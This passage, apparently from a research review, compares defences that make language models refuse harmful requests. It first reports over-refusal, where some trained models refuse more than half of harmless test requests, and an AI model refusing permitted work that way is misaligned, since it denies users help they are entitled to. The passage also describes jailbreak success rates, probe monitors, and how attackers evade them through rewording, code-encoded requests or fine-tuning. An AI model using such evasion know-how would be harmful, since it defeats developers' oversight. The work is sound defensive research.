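| Self-examination | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91–95% | 1.3% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, new opening | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% includes only the probe's false alarms. The model's 14% refusal rate would remain when the probe and model run together, because a monitor can block the model's answers but can't make it answer prompts it refuses.

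The problem and the remedy both extend to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model from 2025. It refused fewer than 25% of harmful requests when its answer already contained 100 harmful tokens. The new-opening version raised refusals above 95%, even after 500 tokens. That version worked less well on a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful cases. The distilled model evidently had information about harm that it did not act on when given a second chance to refuse, as one would expect if the link between recognition and refusal is weak.

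The probe also worked against jailbreaks in the prompt. With a check every 25 tokens, it reduced the average success rate of four attack families on Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%. Deep alignment trains a model to recover from harmful openings, but it gave little protection when a disguised request led the model to write the harmful answer itself. AutoDAN succeeded against the deeply aligned Gemma 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the original.

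These are the strongest results of any method here, but the probe was trained on harmful and harmless conversations, so, like HARC's signal during answers, it may be detecting dangerous subject matter in the text. The low false-alarm rate on XSTest only partly addresses this concern, because an answer about stopping a Python process contains nothing dangerous and even a simple topic detector would let it through. Legitimate work on dangerous subjects, like the matched pairs that Schwarz used, would be a harder test.

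Each check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, whereas a separate guard model took nearly half a second on a 10,000-token answer. The main drawback is that the user may see some harmful text before a check stops the answer. The probe also requires access to the model's hidden states, so a developer who uses the model through a hosted service may only be able to use the slower version.

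### Training a model to state its judgement first

The probe methods extract the model's judgement from hidden states. Another approach trains the model to write its judgement down before it answers, so that the answer depends on it. Deliberative alignment (2024) is an early example. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups it with methods that teach models to imitate safety reasoning, and objects that these usually need many examples or complex rewards based on hand-written safety rules.

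AlphaAlign uses reinforcement learning with a much simpler signal. The model must write its safety reasoning and then an answer. The reward checks the format and whether the answer is a refusal, and compares the second check with a label that marks the request as harmful or harmless:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{harmful request} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r + R_h & \text{harmless request} \end{cases}$$

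$V_f$ is 1 if the format is right, $V_r$ is 1 if the answer is a refusal, and $r_f$ and $r_a$ set the size of each reward. On harmless requests, answers of above-average helpfulness also get a bonus, $R_h$. With $r_f$ and $r_a$ both set to 1, a correctly formatted refusal scores 2 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one. A correctly formatted answer that isn't a refusal scores 1 on either kind of request, plus any bonus.

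The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning, so the model can write whatever leads to the right outcome. Fewer than 200 training steps produced large gains. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-3B before any instruction tuning, without the helpfulness bonus. The model began to identify harmful requests early in training and gradually refused fewer harmless ones. This fits the idea that models learn to recognize harm in pretraining and learn to refuse based on that recognition in later training. But the labels also carry information about harm, so the training could also have improved the recognition.

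Each cell in the next table gives the success rate of PAIR attacks, followed by the share of harmless CoCoNot requests that the model answered.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 67.7%, 88.9% | 10.8%, 88.9% | 44.4%, 96.3% |
| Training on direct refusals | 11.5%, 86.5% | 7.6%, 84.4% | 0.2%, 87.3% |
| Imitation of safety reasoning | 8.6%, 74.9% | 0.8%, 76.8% | 0.2%, 89.4% |
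| Circuit breakers | 5.4%, 87.3% | 3.0%, 93.1% | 0.4%, 98.9% |
| AlphaAlign | 4.6%, 91.3% | 0.6%, 91.3% | 0.2%, 93.1% |

AlphaAlign performed best or tied for best against PAIR in all three models, and it answered many more harmless requests than the model that imitated safety reasoning. However, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen refused more harmless requests than before, and Llama's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 8.3 percentage points.

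Circuit breakers protected Qwen2.5-7B against PAIR much better in *AlphaAlign* than in *HARC*. In *AlphaAlign*, they cut PAIR's success rate to 0.4% and reduced over-refusal, whereas in *HARC* they lowered the PAIR score only from 0.748 to 0.515. The attack prompts and judges differed, but the size of the gap suggests that the circuit-breaker settings mattered too. For *HARC*, Chua and colleagues had to change the published recipe for Qwen because the original trained too weakly, and even then it had only a partial effect. HARC's lead over circuit breakers on Qwen may therefore reflect poor tuning of the circuit breakers. In *AlphaAlign*, however, circuit breakers made Qwen2.5-7B answer more of the plain harmful requests on StrongREJECT, 5.8% instead of 1.9%.

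*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns. At each turn, the model assesses what the user wants, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. The paper presents this as a use for shallow alignment. If the first few words of a response largely determine the rest, they are a good place to put an explicit decision.

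The simplest version rewards the model when its decision in the final turn matches whether the conversation is known to be harmful. An empty reply gets no reward, because otherwise the model could earn it by writing "refuse" and stopping. The reward doesn't otherwise depend on the reply's content. Ma and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, since forcing the decision to "refuse" led to a safe reply in every case, even before training. This is more direct causal evidence than the similarity between directions in HARC, but it covers only the step from the written decision to the reply, and the model must still assess the conversation correctly.

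| Model | Safe replies, average of five multi-turn tests | Safe replies, MHJ | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Harmless XSB requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| With the instructions only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| After training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| With the instructions only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
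| After training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Attacks from MHJ, one of the five tests, succeeded against the trained Llama model 41.5% of the time. MHJ's conversations did not appear in training. The model gave safe replies about 99% of the time on two other tests, whose attack families were included in training. The model seems to have learned familiar attack patterns better than it learned to judge intent.

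Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, although Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. The training data may be partly responsible. Its harmless half consisted of ordinary conversations from UltraChat, in which few requests sound dangerous, so a model can earn nearly full reward by refusing whatever sounds alarming. Probes trained on ordinary data similarly misclassify alarming wording as harmful.

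### Leaving room between answering and refusing

All of these methods have smaller drawbacks if a model that recognizes possible harm has options besides full help and refusal. A harm signal is often uncertain. Suppose a request has a 30% chance of being harmful, and a developer assigns a hypothetical penalty to each mistake.

| Response | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
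| Full answer | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Safe partial answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

With these numbers, partial help is better than either full help or refusal. The model can then answer cautiously when the signal of harm is uncertain, and it needs to refuse only when the signal is strong.

Ma and colleagues tested a version with a third decision, to redirect the conversation safely. During training, a separate classifier judged each reply and accepted either a refusal or a redirection for harmful conversations. The simpler reward couldn't include this option because it compares labels and needs one correct answer. In Qwen3-8B, the three-way version refused 42.6% of harmless XSB requests, compared with 56.8% for the two-way version, but its average safety was also lower, at 87.6% compared with 93.4%. In Llama, the three-way version did slightly better on both measures. The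 two versions had different rewards, so the results don't isolate the effect of the third option. Even the lower over-refusal rates are far above those of the original models.

### What survives further training

A developer who lets customers fine-tune a model needs to know whether its defences will survive. Methods that build a link between recognition and refusal into the weights seem easy to undo with fine-tuning. When Chua and colleagues trained the HARC version of Llama on harmful examples, it returned to its original behaviour after about 160, roughly as many as it takes to undo ordinary refusal training. They suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of what the hidden states represent. Circuit breakers kept some of their effect until about 400 examples. The RepBend model never lost its protection, but it was already refusing almost everything.

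Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. In Gemma 2, 50 steps of ordinary instruction tuning cut the deeply aligned model's refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening from 90% to 10%. The Any-Depth probe still stopped over 99% of such answers after 1,000 steps of the same tuning. When the models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, the probe stopped about 90% of these answers in Gemma 2 and nearly all of them in Llama 2. Latent Guard should also keep working after fine-tuning, since light tuning on harmful examples barely changes its harm score.

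Across different models and measures, these experiments all suggest that fine-tuning weakens refusal sooner than it weakens the harm signal. For a company that hosts the model, a probe is therefore a more durable defence than trained refusal. It gives no protection against someone who has downloaded the weights, who can run the model without the probe. A developer can instead constrain the fine-tuning itself, as Qi and colleagues did for the first few tokens of the answer, but this also works only while the developer controls the training.

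### Recognition, over-refusal and determined attackers

The methods differ most in when they need the model to recognise harm, and this largely determines which requests they miss.

| Method | Recognition that it needs | Effect on over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| HARC | In late layers, by the first 32 tokens of the answer | Mostly lower at 7–8 billion parameters, higher at 70–72 billion |
| Latent Guard | At the end of the request | Could correct 79–100% of the mistaken refusals tested |
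| Sentinel | Just before the answer | Lower, on prompts chosen because models had refused them |
| Any-Depth probe | At any check during the answer | Adds 0.4% on XSTest in Gemma 2 |
| AlphaAlign | In written reasoning about the request | Lower in two models, higher in one |
| ShallowDefend | In a written assessment of the conversation | 1.7 to 3.7 times as high |

None of the main results shows how well a method works against an attacker who knows how it operates. Chua and colleagues say that they did not test such attacks on HARC. The prompts used to test Latent Guard and Sentinel had already defeated the chat models, but nobody had optimised them to defeat the monitors as well. The Any-Depth tests used established attack families. The AlphaAlign tests came closest, because they included PAIR and an optimised-suffix attack, which both search for a successful prompt, but neither was designed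 around AlphaAlign's written judgement. The reported attack success rates are therefore best read as minimums.

If a monitor checks the request, an attacker must make the request look harmless to the model and still get a useful answer. Persuasive rewording often achieved both against Latent Guard. A monitor that checks the answer should be harder to evade, because a useful harmful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form. However, some forms can make the harm harder to detect. In both models that Chua and colleagues examined closely, answers to CodeAttack prompts produced a weaker harm signal than other harmful answers did.
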